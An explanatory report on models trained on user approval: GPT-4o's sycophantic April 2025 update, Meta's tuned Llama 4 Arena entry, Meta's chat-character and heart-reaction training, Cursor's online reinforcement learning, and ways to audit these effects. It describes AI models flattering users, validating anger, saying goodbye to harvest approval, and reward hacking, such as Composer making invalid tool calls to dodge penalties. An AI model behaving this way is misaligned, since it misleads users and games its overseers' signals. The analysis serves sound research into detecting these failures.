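In April 2025, user approval misled the public about two companies' models. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that test users had liked, then withdrew it because it flattered people. Meta's Llama 4 came second in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, with a version that differed from the one people could download.

### Five days in April

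OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, as a quick partial fix. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

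The update flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told by ChatGPT that it "has potential".

The earlier version that OpenAI went back to dated from late March and was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update can't explain all of these, since it was live for only a few days and the company's leaders had been receiving worrying emails since March.

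### How separate changes can add up

The April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to OpenAI's other reward signals, such as correctness and safety. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.30 points lower than a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.60 points higher. A third signal, for up-to-date facts, scores both answers the same.

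| Weights in the total reward | Flattering answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Primary 100% | −0.30 |
| Primary 70%, thumbs 30% | −0.03 |
| Primary 80%, facts 20% | −0.24 |
| Primary 50%, thumbs 30%, facts 20% | +0.03 |

The plain answer still scores higher when either addition is made alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when both are made. The facts signal does not itself favor flattery, but adding it reduces the weight of the signal that scored flattery lower.

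OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the staff reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account includes the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs reward and compare the two. The March version was already sycophantic, so the new reward probably strengthened an existing tendency. OpenAI itself wrote that user feedback was "likely amplifying the shift".

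### Why the tests missed it

Engineers built many candidates for the update, narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and then compared these in an A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well in an A/B test that counts them, whether it earns them by helping users or by flattering them. The test was therefore a poor check on the new reward, which relied on the same kind of approval.

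Choosing the winner from several candidates can add to the problem. Suppose five candidates vary independently in usefulness and flattery, and both traits raise approval equally. On average, the candidate with the highest approval will be more useful and more flattering than a typical one, by 0.8 standard deviations each.

Fixed sets of test questions gave generally good results, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Anthropic, by contrast, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

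Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that employees created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

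The test users had liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Both reactions can be genuine, since a compliment may be pleasant once but grating by the twentieth message. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. But people who complain in public are a self-selected group, and OpenAI published no ratings from after the full release, so it isn't clear whether the typical user disliked the update.

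### Which reforms followed?

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates. It planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers, a choice of personalities and more emphasis on long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI followed through on measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are large improvements, but if similar grading produced both the reward and the results, the model may partly have learned to avoid the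 kinds of sycophancy the grader recognises. In October 2025, OpenAI added a set of tests for emotional reliance.

OpenAI has also kept its promise to announce small changes. A May 2026 note in its *Model Release Notes* describes an update that made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers easier to read, with fewer that were too long or full of bullet points. By late 2025, users could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "quirky". There is no clear public record of the alpha phase.

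It is harder to tell whether concerns about a model's personality can now stop a launch. For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. However, the company lists it among measures for securing a model with dangerous hacking skills, a different purpose from checking whether a chatbot flatters people.

Least is known about long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that the company changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures usefulness over time, but doesn't explain how. The company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on daily return, so that measure can't distinguish a helpful chatbot from a flattering one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of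 raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but didn't remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

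### The Llama 4 model that came second

Meta's entry in Chatbot Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", reached second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which doesn't name Meta. The Arena then added the publicly downloadable version of Maverick, which was in 32nd place on 11 April, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

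The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta said it had tuned this version for "conversationality". The change in rank doesn't show how many votes were due to style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways, and a small difference in score can span many ranks.

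The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't explicitly ban customised models and that the name included "Experimental". But readers had no notice that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

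### The best of 27 scores

A company can also gain by testing many versions of a model and publishing only one score. The Arena told companies the scores of their private variants but published only the score of a model they released. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected Arena contests from January to March 2025 and identified ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta. Meta's all appeared in March, shortly before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models in the Arena.

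Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,200. Because each variant receives a limited number of votes, its measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured score will be about 1,220 on average.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
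| 50 | 22 points |

On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of contests, but it can move a model up several places when many models have similar scores. Most of that lead comes from the first ten or so variants. The Bradley-Terry model cannot correct for this because it treats the published score as an ordinary estimate rather than the luckiest of 27.

Singh and colleagues entered the same small image-reading model on the Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

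### What the Arena disputed

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores gave no evidence of a difference in performance. This is correct. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a typical error of about 11 points, and two identical copies will score 12 points apart on average by chance. But Arena's reply doesn't answer the objection. The two models were identical, and a company that could keep the higher score would benefit from this kind of error.

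The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The Arena's simulation found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports the Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score's typical error is about six points, so the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high. The 10-point error in the example corresponds to about 1,200 votes.

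The gap arises partly because the two sides counted different things. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena objects that the researchers' simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and argues that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. Suppose the 27 variants' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The winner's measured score will then be about 36 points above the variants' true average, with about 25 points coming from a real advantage and 11 from luck.

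New votes shrink the part of a score that came from luck. If the winner in the first example is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, another 1,200 votes on the same model will reduce the excess to about 10 points, and 3,600 new votes will reduce it to 5. But by then the launch announcement may have quoted the original score.

More votes would not remove the other 25 points, because voters really do prefer that variant. They may prefer it for its accuracy or for its emojis. The Arena's calculation assumes that the model voters prefer is the better one, and the Llama 4 entry put that assumption in doubt.

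Testing many variants also brings a company more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of the Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they increased the share of Arena examples in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Still, companies with many variants can learn more about what visitors ask and use this to prepare their next entries.

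### New rules for the ranking

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time, but the Arena did neither. It argued that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. In an early reply on social media, it stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison found this reply disappointing because being able to discard the other scores gave companies a reason to game the ranking.

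The Arena did add warnings. Under a policy published by LMArena, as the organisation then called itself, scores from May 2025 were labelled "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" label replaced or supplemented the "provisional" one for any model tested anonymously before release. The new label covers more models, but it doesn't show how many other variants the company tried, which readers need to know to estimate how much luck contributed to the score.

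A later rule addresses the problem with Llama 4. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required companies that wanted a score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the released model would be identical to the one tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the model again. A newer version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule and still allows companies to test several variants.

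### Two audiences, one measure

OpenAI relied on its own users, and Meta relied on people who visited Arena to compare models. Both companies had tuned a model to please people and then treated people's approval as evidence that the model was good. A larger A/B test or more Arena votes would have reduced random error, but the results would have favored flattery and chattiness just as reliably.

OpenAI gave the model that won its test to all ChatGPT users, then 500 million people a week, so they received the flattery. The Maverick model that Meta released for download was not the chatty version that voters had ranked second, so anyone who chose it for that ranking got a model the voters had never judged.

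## What have companies found when training on live user signals?

Meta and the makers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, have published accounts of training models on the behaviour of real users. These accounts add to the evidence from experiments with simulated users, although the companies chose what to measure and publish. Each company improved the signals it targeted, but each also found a model raising its score in ways that didn't help anyone.

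### How Meta trains its chat characters

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. After the launch, the development cycle worked like this:

1. Meta deploys a model and samples conversations from its traffic. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% of it must be opening exchanges.
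2. Annotators compare pairs of replies and pick the more engaging one. They also flag faults and rewrite poor replies.
3. The team trains reward models on the annotators' choices, and separate classifiers on what users did, such as clicking thumbs-up or continuing the chat.
4. Starting again from Llama 3.1, the team trains a new model, first to imitate good replies and then, through reinforcement learning, to earn high scores from the reward model.
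5. A seven-day A/B test compares the new model with the current one.

The A/B test measures two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which the average user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

Meta repeats the cycle often because its data go out of date. A reward model trained on choices up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of that month's pairs but only 57.5% of December's, where guessing would give 50%. Training the same model on prompts from conversations with its latest version, instead of earlier ones, also raised depth by 10.6%. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train on new user data quickly.

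### How large were the gains?

The table shows how engagement changed with each version released after the launch, and how often a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the previous version's on the same prompt. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
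| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues' figures show that six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. Their text says seven, which is the number that improved on each measure separately. Both gains were statistically significant in four of the six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14).

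Some of the improvement came from new features. Version 9 introduced images on request, and Nie and colleagues credit that feature with the version's entire gain, a 1.7% rise in breadth. Version 10 began sending images unprompted, which they call the main reason for its success. A seven-day test also can't distinguish a lasting improvement from the appeal of something new.

### What went wrong with version 12

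Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, 70.7%, but its win rate on internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors, was 43.7%. When real users tried it, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, slightly more than chance would easily explain. The paper is inconsistent about whether the two win rates come from reward models trained on different traffic or are results on different traffic. In either case, the internal win rate better matched the results with real users.

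Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A reward model is most reliable for replies that resemble those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning favors replies with high scores, and some of the highest scores go to unfamiliar replies that the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, more training raises the score while the replies get worse.

The team then decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The evidence for that limit is thin, since versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user traffic and were among the most successful. The paper says that later versions kept to the limit, but version 14 came after it was set, and another passage puts the limit at 70%.

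A low win rate on internal traffic looks like a better warning. Versions 12, 8 and 15 had the three lowest internal win rates and also the three worst results for breadth. Eight versions are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a second measure is more useful than a cap on the first. Nie and colleagues now also treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning sign.

### Four distortions in thumbs and continued chats

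The classifiers that predicted a thumbs-up or a continued chat mostly ranked versions the same way as the main reward model. But Nie and colleagues concluded that these classifiers were unsuitable as rewards for reinforcement learning, because a model could exploit four distortions in the data.

People often wait to give a thumbs-up until they get what they asked for. Someone planning a birthday party might answer two sensible questions about guests and budget without rating them, then give the finished plan a thumbs-up. The classifier learns to score long, concrete answers higher than clarifying questions. A model trained on its scores may then skip the questions and produce a plan that doesn't fit the guests or the budget.

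Users also tend to give thumbs ratings at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. "Have a good night" therefore predicts approval, even if the user was rating the earlier conversation. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The third distortion is that some uses get a larger share of positive ratings than others. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play and 60% in image requests, and each supplies half of the ratings. A classifier that looks only at the type of conversation will rank a liked reply above a disliked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier appears to recognise good replies even though it uses no information about the replies themselves.

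The user's earlier mood can also affect the score. A person who is enjoying a chat may click on an ordinary reply, while someone who is already annoyed may ignore a good one. Nie and colleagues found that the classifiers gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier messages and too little to the latest reply.

Meta now uses these classifiers only as extra scores in rejection sampling. Models write several replies to a real user's message, and the best-scoring one becomes an example to imitate if its score is high enough.

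The last two distortions should matter less here, because all the candidates answer the same message from the same user, in the same mood. The first two remain, so a friendly goodbye still has an advantage over a useful question. But the method can only choose among replies that the models already write, whereas reinforcement learning can keep changing the model to produce whatever scores highest. That limit probably slows the exploitation but doesn't end it. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a method that learned only from the best conversations also led to manipulation, though more slowly.

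Annotators' judgements have related problems. The main reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations, whatever the quality of the reply. When the team selected the lowest-scoring prompts as the hardest, it got four times too many role-play and romance prompts. It switched to prompts where the scores of different replies varied most, because a wide spread suggests the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

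### Emojis that the reward model couldn't see

Nie and colleagues tested whether a model starts to use too many emojis because the reward model gives higher scores to replies that contain them. They removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

The team thinks the model copies the style of earlier messages in the conversation, since the training prompts were real chats that already contained emojis. However, the reward model might also have given higher scores to an excited tone that tends to come with emojis. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the run with emojis removed from the prompts as well, and the paper doesn't report such a run.

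Meta begins each training cycle from Llama 3.1, and experiments by Roe and colleagues suggest that restarting from the original model usually stops a trait from growing. But the new version's training prompts include the previous version's replies as conversation history, so if the explanation is right, the new version can still pick up old habits. The team now cleans both these prompts and the examples the model imitates, using a program that removes stock phrases such as "OMG" and repairs broken formatting. Repetitive phrases in live chats fell by 60%.

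### The "love" reaction and the early goodbye

A second team at Meta did use a user signal as a direct reward (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). In the Meta AI chatbot, users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one reply in 1,000. The team chose this "love" reaction partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. That is only a correlation, and someone who already likes the product may do both.

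The team trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million replies, of which 10% had received one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely tracked the change in the rate of hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from users.

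| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means about 280 more per million replies. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is calculated as if every reply were independent, although one user can give many hearts.

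The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model. The larger drop, 0.25 points, is noticeable but modest. By the helpfulness model's estimate, an average reply from the original chatbot would beat one from the version trained most heavily on hearts about 56% of the time.

The heart-trained chatbots were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also tried to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. One trained model answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When a user typed gibberish, the version trained with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye again and again.

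Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version. But the milder version used "bye" nearly three times as often as the original, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Here, the goodbye distortion that Nie and colleagues describe affected a model's behaviour.

The goodbyes explain little of the gain. If 2.1% more replies contain "bye" and each is twice as likely to get a heart, the rate would rise by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone, especially since the increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A developer who removed every surplus "bye" would still have to decide whether the extra warmth was an improvement.

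Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two rewards together. The model could then be rewarded for saying goodbye when the user wants to leave, but not in answer to "hello".

### Does more engagement mean that users are better off?

A model trained on heart reactions learned to end conversations, whereas training on engagement rewards a model for prolonging them. Neither signal shows whether the user wanted to stop. Nie and colleagues found that people used Meta's characters more, but did not measure whether those people were happier, less lonely or glad of the time they had spent.

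For entertainment, use is reasonable evidence of enjoyment, because nobody has to chat with a fictional character and bored users can leave. Coming back also takes more effort than clicking a heart, so it may be better evidence of what people value. But engagement would also rise if a lonely user began to chat with a character instead of calling a friend, or if the character made it awkward to say goodbye.

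Averages make it harder to tell these cases apart. Suppose 95% of active users send 20 messages a week and 5% send 200, for an average of 29. If the heaviest users increase to 300, the average rises to 34. This is a 17% gain in depth, nearly as large as Meta's best results, even though 95% of users haven't changed. Whether the change is good depends on how those few heavy users are doing, and the paper reports only averages.

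Depth can rise because the least active users leave, just as average ratings can rise when dissatisfied users leave. Breadth would fall in this case, which is a good reason to report both.

Meta also tracked the style of the replies, and the share with a positive tone rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, and some of it may well be, since they also found fewer replies that lectured the user. But they published no measure of sycophancy, so it is unclear how much of the increase was flattery.

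### Learning from code that programmers accept

Programmers usually want code that works, so their behaviour may be a stricter test of a model than a heart reaction or a longer chat. Cursor has trained two kinds of model on that behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX bought the product in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build.

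The first model, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which they can accept with a keystroke. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

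A suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Without the penalty for rejected suggestions, training would encourage the model to suggest something all the time. If the reward were the acceptance rate alone, training would encourage it to stay silent unless it was nearly certain.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, programmers used to accept 250 of every 1,000 suggestions and reject 750. The new model would make 790 suggestions instead, and programmers would accept about 253 and reject about 537, so they would get about as much useful code with fewer interruptions.

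The simplified reward can still favor safe suggestions over more useful ones. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance earns 0.25, although the function may save much more work. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor's second model, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and can release a new version every five hours. Before each release, Cursor runs fixed tests, including CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions.

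In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The post gives no margins of error. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which could have pleased users even if the code was no better.

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file, when it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded examples with such requests. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Trying earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid request earns 0. Discarding the examples had created a selection bias in the training data, which Cursor removed by counting invalid requests as failures.

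Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply before Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs data had the opposite flaw of favouring long answers over questions. How often a model asks questions may depend less on what users want than on which moments the developer scores.

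### Are coding signals harder to game?

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't getting done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture what users want. Their own examples also offer limited support for the claim that users expose hacks. They caught the surplus of questions by monitoring how often the model made edits, and they don't mention users complaining about it.

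Which signal a company trains on matters a great deal. Programmers accept code before they have used it, and their habits affect whether they accept it. Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. The acceptance rate could therefore change with who uses the product, even if the model stayed the same.

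Rejections are ambiguous too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of such training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. In Copilot Arena, programmers who accepted the lower of two completions took a median of nine seconds. They had more to read than a programmer shown one suggestion, but their times suggest that a ten-second limit could count some careful acceptances as rejections.

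Users' later behaviour is better evidence. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that is still in place after fixed periods. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message for signs of success, such as moving on to another feature, or failure, such as pasting in an error report. The company uses these measures to test changes to the software around its models. It tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, but dropped the idea because it made almost no difference.

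Flattery is unlikely to keep broken code in a project, so these signals should resist the gaming that worked on thumbs and hearts. They are less reliable when nobody notices a fault. Code with a security hole can stay in place for years, and Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to write programs that pass an evaluator's simple tests but fail harder ones. Programmers can also delete good code quickly, such as a prototype that has served its purpose.

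Frequent releases make slow-acting faults harder to trace. At one release every five hours, Cursor could put out more than 30 versions during a seven-day test like Meta's. If a fault takes a week to surface, the model that caused it may have been replaced many times, and later versions will have learned from the same misleading approval.

Cursor currently gets feedback on most of Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work alone for longer and users judge a finished result instead of each edit. A finished result is harder to fake than a plausible first step, but it gives the user much more code to check at once.

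## How can developers detect these effects and limit them?

When a model's approval ratings rise, developers can't tell from the ratings alone whether users got more help or more flattery. To find out, they need a second measurement that training hasn't already pushed up. It could come from a random sample of users, from experts, from the same users at a later date, or from a closer look at particular groups.

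### Asking everyone in a random sample

Developers can pick conversations at random and ask the user in each one for a rating, instead of relying on users who volunteer ratings. Comparing the two sets of ratings shows how much the volunteers differ from other users.

The random Yahoo song ratings that Schnabel and colleagues used come from a study of this kind. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) found that four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among these random ratings than among those the same people gave during normal use of Yahoo's internet radio service. About 1,700 of the ratings in the wider study were for songs that the same person had already rated, and the two ratings mostly agreed. The difference therefore came mainly from which songs people had rated, not from how the study asked for ratings.

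About 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Some 94% said they very often rate songs they love, compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. The station also adapted to each listener's ratings, so people heard fewer of the songs they would have disliked.

The songs in this study were chosen at random, but the participants joined by clicking a link, and the main analysis kept only those with at least ten earlier ratings. A chatbot developer has a similar problem when users ignore a question about whether they are satisfied. If 30% of the users asked respond, and 80% of those are satisfied, true satisfaction among everyone asked could be anywhere from 24%, if all the others were unhappy, to 94%, if they were all happy. If 90% respond and 80% of those are satisfied, the range shrinks to between 72% and 82%. A developer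 may therefore learn more from asking a few hundred users, if nearly all of them reply, than from asking thousands who mostly don't.

A random sample also can't reveal mistakes that users don't notice. All the shoppers Liang and colleagues recruited rated their assistant, but their first ratings didn't distinguish the misleading assistant from the honest one.

### Blind grading by experts

Experts can catch some of these mistakes. The developer gives them a mix of answers users liked and answers picked at random, without showing the ratings or the name of the model. Suppose the experts find a serious error in 8% of the random answers and 12% of the popular ones. Training on approval would then favour answers that are more likely to contain serious errors. Without the random answers, the developer couldn't tell whether 12% was unusual. The developer hides the ratings because a good general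 impression can make people more lenient about factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues found with crowdworkers.

In *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, Stray (2023) proposes regularly grading systems that choose which reports an intelligence analyst sees. Intelligence agencies already have scales for rating the quality of analysis, and evaluators could use one to score a sample of the system's output. Stray thinks no such system is credible without this grading, but leaves open who would do it. Ordinary analysts have other duties, and a special team costs money. Stray also concedes that human grading can make a system only as unbiased as a careful analyst.

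Persuasive mistakes can fool experts too, particularly if they have only a few minutes per answer. Experts also lack information that isn't in the conversation. For example, if a user describes a quarrel with their sister, an expert who rates the answer has read only the user's side, as the chatbot had.

### How many conversations must an audit cover?

Grading is expensive, so developers may be tempted to check a couple of hundred conversations and stop if they look fine. If a share *h* of all conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones include no harmful conversation is

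(1 − *h*)^*n*

The last row of the table uses the rate at which *Who's in Charge?* found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Chance that 200 random ones include none | Number needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | about 150 |
| 0.1% | 82% | about 3,000 |
| 0.076% | 86% | about 3,900 |

If an audit of 200 conversations finds no harmful ones, that is good evidence that the rate of harmful conversations is below about 1.5%, but not that it is much lower. In a service with a million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 harmful ones daily. The 1.5% figure also assumes that graders recognise harm when they see it. If they notice only half of it, the chance of finding none at a true rate of 2% rises from 1.8% to 13%.

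Developers can find rare harm while reading fewer conversations if a model screens them first. *Who's in Charge?* used a small Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations before a larger one classified the rest. In tests, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and the screen flags 900 of these along with 1% of the harmless ones. About one in 12 of the 10,890 flagged conversations is then harmful. People who read 200 of them can expect to find about 17 harmful ones, whereas 200 unscreened conversations would probably contain none.

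The developer still needs to read some of the conversations that the screen didn't flag, because the 100 it missed may have something in common. If the same company made the screening model and the chatbot, for example, the screening model may fail to flag a kind of flattery that the chatbot often produces.

### Asking again when users know the outcome

Some users can judge an answer properly only later, after the television has arrived or the message to a former partner has had its effect. In the shopping experiment, participants rated the misleading assistant much lower once they learned what they had bought. Liang and colleagues also found that the first ratings were related to how much each shopper benefited when the assistant was trained with hindsight, but they found no detectable link when it was trained on immediate ratings. A developer who collects only immediate ratings therefore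 learns least about a model trained on such ratings, which is the model that most needs checking.

Many people don't answer follow-up surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) replied, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The people who didn't reply may have been doing better or worse than those who did. To account for this, the researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of replying and then adjusts for unmeasured traits that could affect both replying and well-being. The correction depends on assumptions about the people who didn't reply, which can't be checked without their answers.

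*Who's in Charge?* found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values by following a chatbot's advice. The paper treats this figure as a probable minimum because people who regret following the advice may never tell the chatbot. Ratings collected later also fail to reveal false beliefs that users still hold. Someone who follows sound advice but has bad luck may rate it poorly, so developers need data on many outcomes before attributing poor ratings to the model's advice.

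### Splitting the results by user and use

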